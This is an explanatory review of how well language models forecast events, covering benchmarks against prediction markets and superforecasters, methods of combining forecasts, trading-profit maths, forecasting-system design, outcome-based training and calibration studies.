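Good Judgment suspects that the leading systems mostly repackage market prices, noting that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus found 77 forecasters with correlations above 0.95, and one anonymous system whose forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market 67% of the time. But half of the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, where competent forecasters would usually agree with the market anyway. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price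 of 36% is about right."

### How a weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one

A model that forecasts less accurately than the market may still provide information that the market price lacks. Suppose a market gives ten events a 60% chance each, and six happen. Its Brier score is 0.24. A model gives five of the events a 90% chance, and four of those happen. It gives the other five a 10% chance, and two of those happen. The model scores 0.25, which is worse than the market. Averaging the two forecasts gives 75% for the first five events and 35% for the others, and this scores 0.2025, better than either forecast alone. The model's forecasts separated more likely events from less likely ones but were badly overconfident, and averaging them with the market's reduced that overconfidence.

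Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out the general condition. Let g be the outside forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The combined forecast moves some fraction λ of the way from g to f:

combined forecast = g + λ(f − g).

If d = f − g is the disagreement and e = g − y is the outside forecast's error, the best fraction and the resulting improvement in Brier score are

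λ = −mean(d × e) / mean(d²), improvement = mean(d × e)² / mean(d²).

The improvement depends on whether the model's differences from the outside forecast tend to correct that forecast's errors. In the example, the best λ is 0.08/0.17, or 0.47, so a plain average (λ = 0.5) was nearly ideal. If the differences are unrelated to the errors, the best λ is zero and the model adds nothing, however confident its forecasts are.

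Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 resolved questions with four open models from the gpt-oss and Llama families. The models had no search tools and did not see the outside forecast, which came from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The combining program used questions that had already resolved to learn how much weight to give each forecaster. It learned separate weights for each source, but kept them close to the overall weights where a source had few past questions.

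The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, compared with 0.0757 for the recalibrated outside forecast. The combination scored 0.0732, which was 3.35% better than the outside forecast (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The model helped to improve the outside forecast even though its own error was 25% higher. The gain was modest, about half a point on the Brier Index, and it varied with the source.

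| Source of the outside forecast | Questions | Outside forecast | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold, a play-money market | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| INFER, a forecasting crowd | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
| Statistical models of US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 |

The Polymarket gain was not statistically significant. Across markets and crowds, the combined weight on the four models fell from 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. A likely explanation is that busy markets already reflect most of the information in the models' forecasts, though busy and quiet markets may also cover different kinds of questions.

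Showing the models the outside forecast roughly halved the improvement they could add to it, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 in Brier score. A model that has seen the price tends to stay near it, which loses some of the model's independent information. It is therefore better to get the model's forecast first and combine it with the price afterwards. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) showed models the price in markets on which words executives would say in earnings calls, and asked them to assess it critically. Combining the resulting forecasts with the price still improved accuracy, so showing models the price does not always remove the benefit.

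Tiwari and colleagues' main result comes from a backtest. They left a gap of at least 31 days between each model's training cutoff and the forecast date, but this can't rule out leakage. On 1,173 later questions they had set aside, the gain was similar, at 0.00227, but its interval ran from −0.00040 to 0.00494, so the result is also consistent with no gain. The models they tested were weaker than the leading systems of 2026, which might produce a larger gain, especially with search.

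### When models beat the market

A model is most likely to beat the market price before many people have traded. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing. The models could search the web but did not see the market price. The table shows the skill scores of the three best models relative to the market price at the same moment. A positive score means the model beat the market.

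| Time in the market's life | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi-k2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +0.167 | +0.085 | +0.118 |
| One quarter | +0.059 | −0.095 | −0.022 |
| Halfway | −0.136 | −0.344 | −0.311 |
| Three quarters | −0.165 | −0.595 | −0.579 |
| Just before closing | −0.829 | −0.960 | −0.942 |

Four of the ten models forecast better than the market price just after opening, but none did from the halfway point on. The steep fall in skill score at the end exaggerates how far the models trail the market, because the market's error is very small by then. If the market's error is 0.01 and a model's is 0.02, the skill score is −1, even though both forecasts are excellent.

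The models also did better when the market was unsure. Seven of the ten forecast more accurately than the market when prices were between 40% and 60%, but all ten did much worse than the market when prices were below 10% or above 90%. When Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed with the market by more than 20 percentage points, its forecast was better in 81% of cases in the middle range but only 20% of cases at the extremes. Dominus found a similar pattern on ForecastBench, where the average forecaster did best relative to the market when prices were near 50%.

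Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the same 150 markets appear at all five points, so the early leads could partly be luck. Half of the markets had trading volumes of $35,000 or less. Later news may also have leaked through the date filter on the models' searches, and this risk is greatest on a market's opening day, when the most news is still to come. But leakage through search cannot explain all of the early leads, because GPT-5.2 had a skill score of +0.125 just after opening without any search.

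### Federal Reserve decisions

US interest-rate decisions are an especially hard test for language models, because futures traders and prediction markets follow them closely. *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a study in which Kalshi, a prediction market, beat professional forecasters. Even if a market always favours the right decision, a forecaster could still give better probabilities, for example by putting 100% on that decision when the market puts 92% on it.

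The *Financial Times* compared an AI forecasting system with the market and superforecasters in a backtest of Fed decisions from November 2024 onwards. Good Judgment, which had a commercial interest in the result, described the test in July 2026. The AI matched the market. According to its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", so its accuracy may have come largely from the market.

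Superforecasters have done better than the market on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites a *Financial Times* analysis in which they were 30% more accurate on average than futures in 2024 and 2025. Before the September 2025 cut, they put its chance at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system briefly fell below 90%. Single examples like this are weak evidence, because a forecast of 100% always scores best when the event happens. The AI test also covered few decisions, since the Fed normally meets only eight times a year. Still, the superforecasters' record shows that it is possible to beat this market, and the AI system had not done so in this test.

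### From a better forecast to a trading profit

A contract that costs q and has a true chance t of paying 1 earns its buyer t − q on average. The trader's own forecast, p, affects the profit only through the choice of side and the size of the bet. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show how accuracy and profit are related. In the simplest case, a yes-or-no contract with no trading costs, a trader who buys 2(p − q) contracts has an expected profit of

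2(p − q)(t − q) = [(t − q)² − (t − p)²] + (p − q)².

A negative number of contracts means betting on "No". The term in square brackets is the forecaster's expected advantage over the price in Brier score. The last term is the squared distance between the forecast and the price, which is never negative. The rule therefore has a positive expected profit whenever the forecast is better than the price, if trading costs are small.

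The distance term also means that a bad forecaster can make money. Suppose a "Yes" contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the event happens. The event's true probability is 60%, and the forecaster says 90%. The price is closer to the truth than the forecast is, but the forecaster still buys "Yes" and earns 10 cents per contract on average.

Other betting rules can lose money on good forecasts. Suppose ten contracts each cost 50 cents. For nine of them, the forecaster estimates a 52% chance and the true chance is 47%. For the tenth, both are 70%. The forecaster's average Brier score is better than the market's, but a trader who buys one of each contract expects to lose 3 cents on each of the nine and gain 20 cents on the tenth, a total loss of 7 cents. A trader who bets in proportion to the gap between forecast and price expects a profit, because most of the money goes on the tenth contract.

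Bets can also be too large. The Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets to maximize long-run growth, assumes the forecast is exactly right. For the 50-cent contract with a forecast of 90%, it gives a bet of 80% of the trader's money. If the true chance is 60%, a trader who keeps betting this fraction will typically lose about a quarter of their remaining money per bet, even though each bet has a positive expected profit.

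Gu and colleagues applied several betting rules to 94,453 archived forecasts by 18 models. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had significantly better Brier scores than the market, and simulated bets sized in proportion to their disagreement with the market price returned 39%, 29% and 27%, respectively. One version of GPT-5.5 scored slightly worse than the market but still returned 17%. Most of the 18 models lost money. The simulation included the gap between buying and selling prices but assumed that bets did not move the price, which is unrealistic for large sums.

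The study also tested Gemini 3 with real money on Kalshi, where it turned $200 into $360.67 in 26 days. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%, so much of the profit came from a few trades. Fees came to $26.31, or 13% of the starting money. One author works for Kalshi, which benefits when people trade.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger real-money test, in which six models each had $10,000 to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. The models chose their own bets, up to 15% of the account per market. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. On Polymarket, where they could choose from all the markets, the same models lost an average of only 1.1% over a shorter period.

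The same forecasts can make or lose money depending on the betting rule. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed one set of archived forecasts under five rules. Equal bets lost 10.7%, bets in proportion to the forecast's disagreement with the market price lost 55.5%, and the rules of the researchers' own trading system gained 15.9%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always forecasting 50%, so the larger disagreements were probably often mistakes. This is why Gu and colleagues' rule needs forecasts that are better than the price. The gain is weak evidence that the system would keep making money, because it was only $131 from 42 trades, and some of it came from bets that had not yet resolved.

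### Vendors' profit claims

Some companies describe much larger profits. According to Astral Codex Ten, the founder of Preseen said in mid-2026 that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which would mean doubling the money about once every two weeks. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction. The blogger believed both claims but did not report any audited accounts.

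The claims may be true, but they are poor evidence of how accurate language models are in general. Founders whose systems lost money have little reason to tell a blogger. A system may also profit through speed, by checking hundreds of small markets each week and betting before anyone corrects the prices. Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat the gain, because the system had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi and competitors with similar systems had arrived. A vendor would need to publish every forecast with the market price at the time to show forecasting skill, and a complete record of its bets, including fees and losses, to show trading skill.

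## How to get better forecasts out of a language model

Many of the best forecasting systems run on commercial models that anyone can use. They differ from an ordinary chatbot in how they use the model. A typical system splits the question into parts, searches for evidence, weighs it against the base rate, drafts several forecasts, combines them and adjusts the result.

Halawi and colleagues built an early system of this kind in 2024. A language model wrote search queries, software fetched news articles, and the model then reasoned over them. The system approached the accuracy of human crowds, but the model wrote all its queries before reading any articles, so it could not run new searches based on what it found.

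Newer systems let the model choose each search based on the results of the last. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes Bridgewater's system, in which ten runs of a model research the question separately and each give a probability. A supervisor run looks for disagreements among the ten and searches again to settle them. A recalibration formula then moves the result away from 50%.

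*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* presents a 2026 system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), which takes up to ten steps per question and combines five runs. On 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025, BLF had a Brier Index of 73.3, compared with 70.8 for Cassi's system and 69.9 for a baseline that used only market prices and historical base rates, with no language model. The comparison with Cassi somewhat favours BLF, because BLF was tested on past questions while Cassi submitted its forecasts live.

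Alur and colleagues tested most of their steps separately on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Change to the system | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three fixed searches instead of none | 0.1230 | 0.1174 |
| Searches chosen one at a time instead of fixed | 0.1174 | 0.1140 |
| Average of ten runs instead of one run | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
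| Supervisor's revision of the average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Recalibration of the average | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

### Splitting the question

Breaking a question into parts can give a system more specific things to search for. Suppose the question is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The system might search separately for what the monthly figures already show, what economists expect, and how often growth rises after a quarter that strong.

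There is little direct evidence on how much this step helps. In Metaculus' spring 2026 survey of bot makers, bots that researched subquestions tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.24 and could easily be chance (p = 0.129). BLF keeps a list of open questions and uses it to write the next search query, instead of splitting the question once at the start.

### Searching for evidence

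Search helped the AIA Forecaster most when the model could choose its own queries and the search provider was good. With the weaker of two providers, three fixed queries improved the Brier score only from 0.1230 to 0.1217, while letting the model choose its searches one at a time brought it to 0.1182. In a comparison over three tournament seasons, described in Metaculus' May 2026 review, no provider had a consistent advantage, so the best provider in one test may not be the best in another.

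Fixed queries help to explain why some earlier studies, including the first ForecastBench paper, found no benefit from search. Another reason is that those studies often put the market price in the prompt, and the price already reflects much of the news. Alur and colleagues tested the effects of search and price on ForecastBench's market questions. With neither, the model's Brier score was 0.116. Adding the price alone improved it to 0.103, search alone to 0.085, and both together to 0.075. Copying the market price would have scored 0.096.

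A live test in August 2025 found a much larger benefit from search. On 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. The score without search was worse than always answering 50%. The questions were a year newer than those in the backtest, so the model's knowledge was probably more out of date. The sample is small, but leaks cannot explain the result.

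### FABENCH: eight models with and without search

The most detailed recent test of search is FABENCH, from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. It has 287 yes-or-no questions in nine fields, including finance, health, sport and weather. Language models wrote 254 of them, and the other 33 came from Polymarket. Every question asks for a forecast as of 1 July 2026.

Eight models answered the questions in four settings:

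- no search at all
- an archive of about 20 million English news pages saved before 1 July, plus old versions of Wikipedia articles
- web search, with a second model withholding pages that contained later information
- the archive and the screened web together.

The screening model was given neither the question nor the answer, so it could not favour pages that pointed towards the outcome. The forecasting models could make up to 100 searches and page requests per question. The table gives their Brier Index and the average number of pages they opened when they had access to both sources.

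| Model | No search | Archive | Web | Both | Pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 4.0 |
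| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 0.6 |

Search improved every model's forecasts in every setting. Leaks of later information probably explain little of this gain, because the archive contains only pages saved before the forecast date and still provided about four-fifths of it. Having both sources gave no model a statistically significant advantage over having either one alone.

Models that opened more pages gained more from search (rank correlation 0.83). A model's accuracy without search was a poor predictor of its gain (0.24). Kimi K3 ranked near the bottom without search but joined the leading group with it, opening an average of 6.6 pages per question.

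Eight models are too few to show that opening more pages causes better forecasts, and some details suggest a weaker link. Qwen3.8-27B opened almost as many pages as GPT-6 Astra but gained little more than half as much. With the archive alone, GPT-6 Astra opened only 0.4 pages per question, yet it scored 0.6 points lower than with both sources on questions that all the models answered. The text in the search results apparently provided most of the useful information.

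Processing more text also costs more. With both sources, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 968,000 input tokens per question, compared with 206,000 for GPT-6 Astra and 55,000 for Claude Opus 5.5, although their scores were within a point of one another.

Even with search, the forecasts were far from perfect. GPT-6 Astra's index of 58.4 corresponds to a Brier score (mean squared error) of 0.173, only about 31% lower than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The outcome was "yes" for 62% of the questions, so a forecaster who knew that rate in advance and always answered 62% would have scored 0.236. GPT-6 Astra's score was about 27% lower than that.

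The average index varied by field, from 49.1 for culture and 49.8 for weather to 63.2 for health. Adding the web to the archive helped most in technology, health and culture, where the decisive information is often on a company's or regulator's website. Search slightly lowered the average score on geopolitics. The researchers suggest this was because the coverage was mostly commentary and competing predictions.

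Search looked less useful on an earlier set of 232 questions, written for 1 March 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 54.1 without search, 52.6 with the archive and 53.6 with the web, and the two other models tested changed by less than two points. Models could make only 20 searches and page requests per question in this version, which may have been too few. The benefit of search therefore depends on the system and the questions as well as on the model.

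#### Comparison with the market

For 54 of the 287 questions, FABENCH also has a Polymarket price from just before the forecast date. Without search, every model scored 1.8 to 10.8 points below the market. With both sources, six models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it.

Matching the market on 54 questions is encouraging, but many of these markets were thinly traded and so probably easy to match. Among the 33 questions taken from Polymarket, the median market had only about $10,400 in trades over its lifetime. For many of the other 21, the corresponding contract had slightly different rules for deciding the outcome.

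### Weighing evidence against the base rate

Once a system has found evidence, it has to decide how far the evidence should move the forecast away from the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the event will happen / chance of seeing it if the event will not).

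Suppose the base rate is 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9. If a news report is six times as likely to appear when the event is going to happen as when it isn't, the new odds are 6 to 9, or 40%. Counting the same evidence more than once makes the forecast too extreme. If five newspapers repeat one agency report and the model treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by six for each newspaper and arrives at 99.9% instead of 40%.

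BLF imitates this process in words. After each search, the model rewrites a short summary of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The summary raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro (95% confidence interval 1.95 to 4.25) and by 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4 the index fell by 0.4, which could be chance, so a design that helps one model may not help another. A version that asked the model for the likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule explicitly was less accurate than the version with the informal summary.

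*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also tested giving the model a calculated base rate for questions generated from datasets. This made almost no difference, because the model could find more specific data itself. A base rate is probably more useful to a model that can't look up the history.

FABENCH has a good example of evidence correctly overriding a base rate. The models had to forecast whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July, when the bank ended up raising it. Without search, the models extrapolated from a long run of unchanged rates and gave a 60–83% chance that the rate would stay the same. With search, they found a split vote at the bank, guidance from its governor and rising inflation, and every model lowered its forecast to 30% or less.

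#### Three ways models misused evidence

With search, the models' average forecast went from worse than a constant forecast of 50% to better on 41 FABENCH questions, and from better to worse on 11. On another 76 questions, it was worse than 50% with or without search. The researchers traced eight difficult or revealing cases and described three kinds of error.

**Models can trust a specific rumour over a newer official statement.** One question asked whether India's space agency would launch the uncrewed Gaganyaan G1 mission by 15 September. With the news archive, no model put the chance above 40%. With web search, four models put it between 50% and 75%. Two of them cited a launch window circulating on social media, although the head of the programme had more recently pointed to the end of the year or later. The mission did not launch by that date.

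Language models can go wrong by following a consensus that is itself wrong. Models gave a 72–99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. Some models had found pessimistic forecasts but treated them as unlikely. The 99% forecast was overconfident, but 72% may have been reasonable given the information available, and a single surprise isn't enough to show that it was too high.

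**Applying a true fact to the wrong case.** One question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. Models read that a gold coin would take months to produce and applied that timetable to every Trump coin. They missed a $1 coin that the Mint released on a faster schedule. With both sources, no model put the chance of a release by the deadline above 35%.

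These three examples show how the errors arise but not how common they are. Seven of the 11 questions on which search misled the models were about finance, but none of the examples is about finance.

### Drafting several forecasts and combining them

A model's forecast varies from run to run, partly because the model searches for different things each time. Averaging the forecasts from several runs reduces this noise. In Alur and colleagues' test, the average of ten runs scored 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single run picked at random (lower is better). The difference equals the variance between runs, so individual forecasts were typically about 6 or 7 percentage points from their average.

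The median, the middle forecast, did equally well at 0.1138, and one wild answer barely affects it. If five runs give 70%, 72%, 75%, 78% and 5%, the mean is 60% but the median is 72%.

#### Why the errors must differ

Averaging helps only to the extent that forecasts make different mistakes. Suppose each of n forecasts misses the true probability by an error with variance v, and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average's error is

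v × (r + (1 − r)/n).

If the errors are independent (r = 0), averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance to 10% of a single forecast's. If r = 0.8, the variance falls only to 82%, and adding more forecasts can't bring it below 80%. Runs of one model share its training data and usually find many of the same articles, so their errors are strongly correlated. Accordingly, the AIA Forecaster's score improved sharply between one and five runs but only slightly between five and fifteen.

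Developers try to reduce this correlation by using different models or different information. According to Metaculus' review, the forecasting company Mantic got the best results in its experiments by combining Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a model it had trained itself. In FABENCH, averaging a model's archive-based and web-based forecasts scored at least as well as giving the model both sources at once for six of the eight models, though the average used two runs. Asking one model to play several personalities seems to help little, if at all.

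#### Why more forecasters can make a team worse

In summer 2026, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, nearly matching Metaculus' professional forecasters. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. When the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability of 80%, the larger team typically gave it only about 71%.

Choosing forecasters by their record on other questions and combining only the good ones works better than combining them all. Adding enough weak forecasters would do little harm if their errors were random, but if they share a weakness, such as an old model or poor research, the combined forecast inherits it. Suppose three well-informed bots forecast 80% and seven uninformed ones forecast 50%. The median is 50%, the same as it would be without the three well-informed bots.

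#### Using a model to judge the drafts

A language model can also read all the drafts and choose a final answer, as Halawi and colleagues proposed. Alur and colleagues found that this method scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Having the model pick the best draft resulted in a score of 0.1191.

Their own supervisor searches for facts that would settle the disagreement and replaces the average only when it has high confidence in its revision. It scored 0.1125, which is only 0.0015 better than the plain average. That gain is slightly smaller than the difference between the study's two estimates of a single run's score (0.1182 and 0.1199). A similar method did worse than the average in preliminary tests by BLF's developer. Anyone building a system could reasonably start with the median and add a supervisor only if their own tests show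 a benefit.

Averaging a model's forecast with a market price can also improve it. On 1,610 forecasts for actively traded markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster scored 0.106, so its forecasts contained some information that the price lacked.

### Adjusting the result

Alur and colleagues found that their model was too cautious, often forecasting 60% when it should have forecast 85%. Recalibration improved the score of the ten-run average from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than from any other step after the search. Alur and colleagues report the same score, 0.1076, for the complete system with its supervisor, so it is unclear whether the supervisor still improves the forecasts after recalibration.

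The same adjustment did not clearly improve BLF's forecasts with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correction fitted to a cautious model can make a more confident model's forecasts worse. Many systems also keep forecasts within a fixed range, such as 2% to 98%. This limits the damage when a model misreads a question or treats an open question as already decided.

### Training a model on outcomes

Developers can also train the model to forecast. They collect questions with known outcomes, have the model forecast the answers using only information from before the outcomes, and use a proper score as the reward. A common reward is one minus the squared error, so a perfect forecast earns 1 and a completely wrong one earns 0.

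GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the model gives 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% in four attempts. If the event happens, the rewards are 0.99, 0.91, 0.75 and 0.51, so training favours the first two answers. If it does not happen, training favours the last two. Over many questions, a forecast earns the highest average reward when its probability matches how often such events happen.

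In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The table compares it with other forecasters on Polymarket questions held back from training.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Best trained model, average of seven runs | 0.190 | 0.062 |
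| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model was significantly more accurate than OpenAI's o1, which was probably 10 to 100 times larger, but it remained well behind the market. A model trained the same way on about 10,000 questions, without averaging, had scored 0.199. The improvement to 0.190 may have come from a larger training set, the averaging or both.

#### Outcomes or market prices as the target

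Levy tested how much the randomness of outcomes interferes with learning, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. He rewarded one copy of a small model for giving the right answer. For a second copy, he treated the answer as a percentage chance and drew a random "yes" or "no" from it, so the model saw only the draw. In one run, the second copy's results were closer to the first copy's. In another run, with different random draws, they were closer to those of a model that had learned only the answer format.

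Levy therefore preferred market prices as the target, and his trained model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to them than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But he had trained it to match prices, and a model that learns to imitate prices has no obvious way to beat them. An experiment in Metaculus' review illustrates the risk. A prompt tuned to match the site's community forecasts came closer to them than the original prompt did, but in a live tournament it averaged 2.76 points per question, against 4.71 for the original. Larger sets of real outcomes reduce the noise without this problem.

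#### Finding enough questions

Turtel and colleagues' larger training set had about 100,000 questions, far more than people could write by hand. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generate questions from news articles to train a model called OpenForecaster. Their instructions require an answer of one to three words that appears in the article and has only one correct form. The method is inexpensive, but the questions need careful checking because more than 40% of those selected contained the answer before editing.

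Training can also teach a model to research a question before forecasting. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains an open Qwen model to search for evidence, with market prices hidden so that it cannot copy them. The training uses about 2,100 questions, with eight attempts at each. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use questions about events that have not happened yet, so no outcome can leak, but training has to wait for the events. They report better forecasts after eight days of training.

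#### Is the training worth it?

According to Metaculus' review, outcome training can bring small open models, including OpenForecaster, close to an earlier generation of commercial models, but in most published work they did not match the best commercial models of the time. Mantic is a partial exception, since its training raised the much larger gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8 points in a backtest, level with Gemini 3 Pro. A small trained model is cheaper to run, which matters to anyone who needs thousands of forecasts a day. For a few important questions, a leading commercial model with good search is the simpler choice.

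Training is also a poor substitute for current information. FABENCH included two models that had been trained to give calibrated probabilities but could not search. They scored 49.0 and 50.5, about the same as always answering 50%.

### How much is system design worth?

In autumn 2025, the five best specially designed bots beat a simple bot running the same kind of model by 5 to 11 peer points per question. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that good design improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in models. The range across the five bots is roughly 6 to 12 months.

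This probably overestimates what a typical developer would gain, because the top five bots in a tournament owe part of their lead to luck. In the first four tournaments, the choice of model mattered most, and simple bots with leading models finished in the top five. Design began to make a visible difference once nearly everyone used a leading model. In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general models are about six months behind specialised systems, which is at the lower end of the same range.

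#### What the surveys of bot makers can tell us

Metaculus asks bot makers how their systems work and compares the answers with tournament results. Its autumn 2025 survey had 39 respondents, 29 of whom had won prizes. Several apparent lessons from that survey did not hold in the spring 2026 analysis, which covered up to 42 bots.

| Practice | Correlation with score, autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
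| Capping extreme forecasts | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
| Using more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Spending more hours on development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The two surveys used somewhat different groups and scores, but chance probably explains many of these changes. The spring analysis tested 33 features, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The strongest result was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast (p = 0.007). If no feature had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one result that strong would appear about one time in five.

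The surveys also can't rule out that a practice helps. With 42 bots, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be significant even in a single test, so modest benefits would usually go unnoticed. The surveys can't separate the effect of one practice from another either, since developers who use more sources may also have better models or more time. Bots that combined several forecasts scored slightly lower in spring (−0.19, p = 0.236), but Alur and colleagues' experiment is much better evidence about combining forecasts because it compared one run with ten on the same questions.

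Ordinary software errors can outweigh all these choices. Nostreambot, the highest-ranked open-source bot in autumn 2025, lost 80 points on one question because of a units error and about 150 more because it missed ten questions.

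## Whether the probabilities can be taken at face value

A company might expedite every delivery that has at least a 30% chance of being late. That rule works only if deliveries given a 30% chance of being late are late about 30% of the time. Studies from 2025 and 2026 reach conflicting conclusions on whether language models are calibrated well enough for such uses. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the researchers asked for the probability and what information they gave the models.

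### Overconfident and overcautious forecasts

The best calibration results come from Prophet Arena, a live benchmark built on Kalshi's markets. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave every model the same news and current market prices for 1,367 events. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, was about 4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 (0.041), GPT-5 (0.042) and Grok 4 (0.043), compared with 7 for the market itself. Weaker models had errors of up to 20 points. Sport made up 76% of the events, and the prices gave every model a sensible starting point, so the results may not carry over to questions without a market.

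*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) found much worse calibration on 300 Kalshi questions. The five models received only each question and its rules, with no news or prices.

| Model | Average confidence in its answer | Answers correct | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
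| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |

All five models were overconfident, by 4.5 to 16 percentage points. Answers given with more than 90% confidence should be wrong less than 10% of the time, but every model was wrong more often than that.

Nel also reports an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but this is probably an artefact of the prompt, which asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once. Yet only 40% of the questions resolved "yes" and it was right on 65%, so it must often have answered "no". It apparently gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so the scoring counted a confident "no" as a confident "yes". The table avoids this problem by comparing confidence in the chosen answer with how often that answer was right.

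Other forecasts are too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues had this problem with their system, and changing the prompt did little to fix it. Averaging several runs can make it worse. Suppose two runs each start from 50%, find a different piece of good evidence and arrive at 80%. If the two pieces are independent, together they justify 94%, but the average is 80%.

The prompt can also turn overconfidence into underconfidence. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that most models were overconfident about events they rated as likely. But when prompted to give the forecast as part of a story, two Claude Sonnet models assigned a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

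### When calibration is not the main problem

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without search, news or prices. They split the Brier score of Claude Opus into its parts. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the result was

0.012 (calibration error) − 0.034 (resolution) + 0.215 (uncertainty) = 0.193.

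A calibration error of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points. Removing this error would still leave a score of 0.181, compared with 0.215 for always forecasting the base rate. The larger problem is low resolution, meaning that the model, given only the question, could not separate likely events from unlikely ones very well.

### Subject, time and reasoning effort

Scores in the same study varied more between subjects than between Claude models. The four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.12 to 0.17 on weather and 0.20 to 0.21 on sport. Geopolitics was the best large category for Claude Opus 4.1 (0.102) and the worst for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.229), although both answered the same 34 questions. The study separates calibration from resolution only for all subjects together, so the better weather scores may reflect easier questions rather than better calibration.

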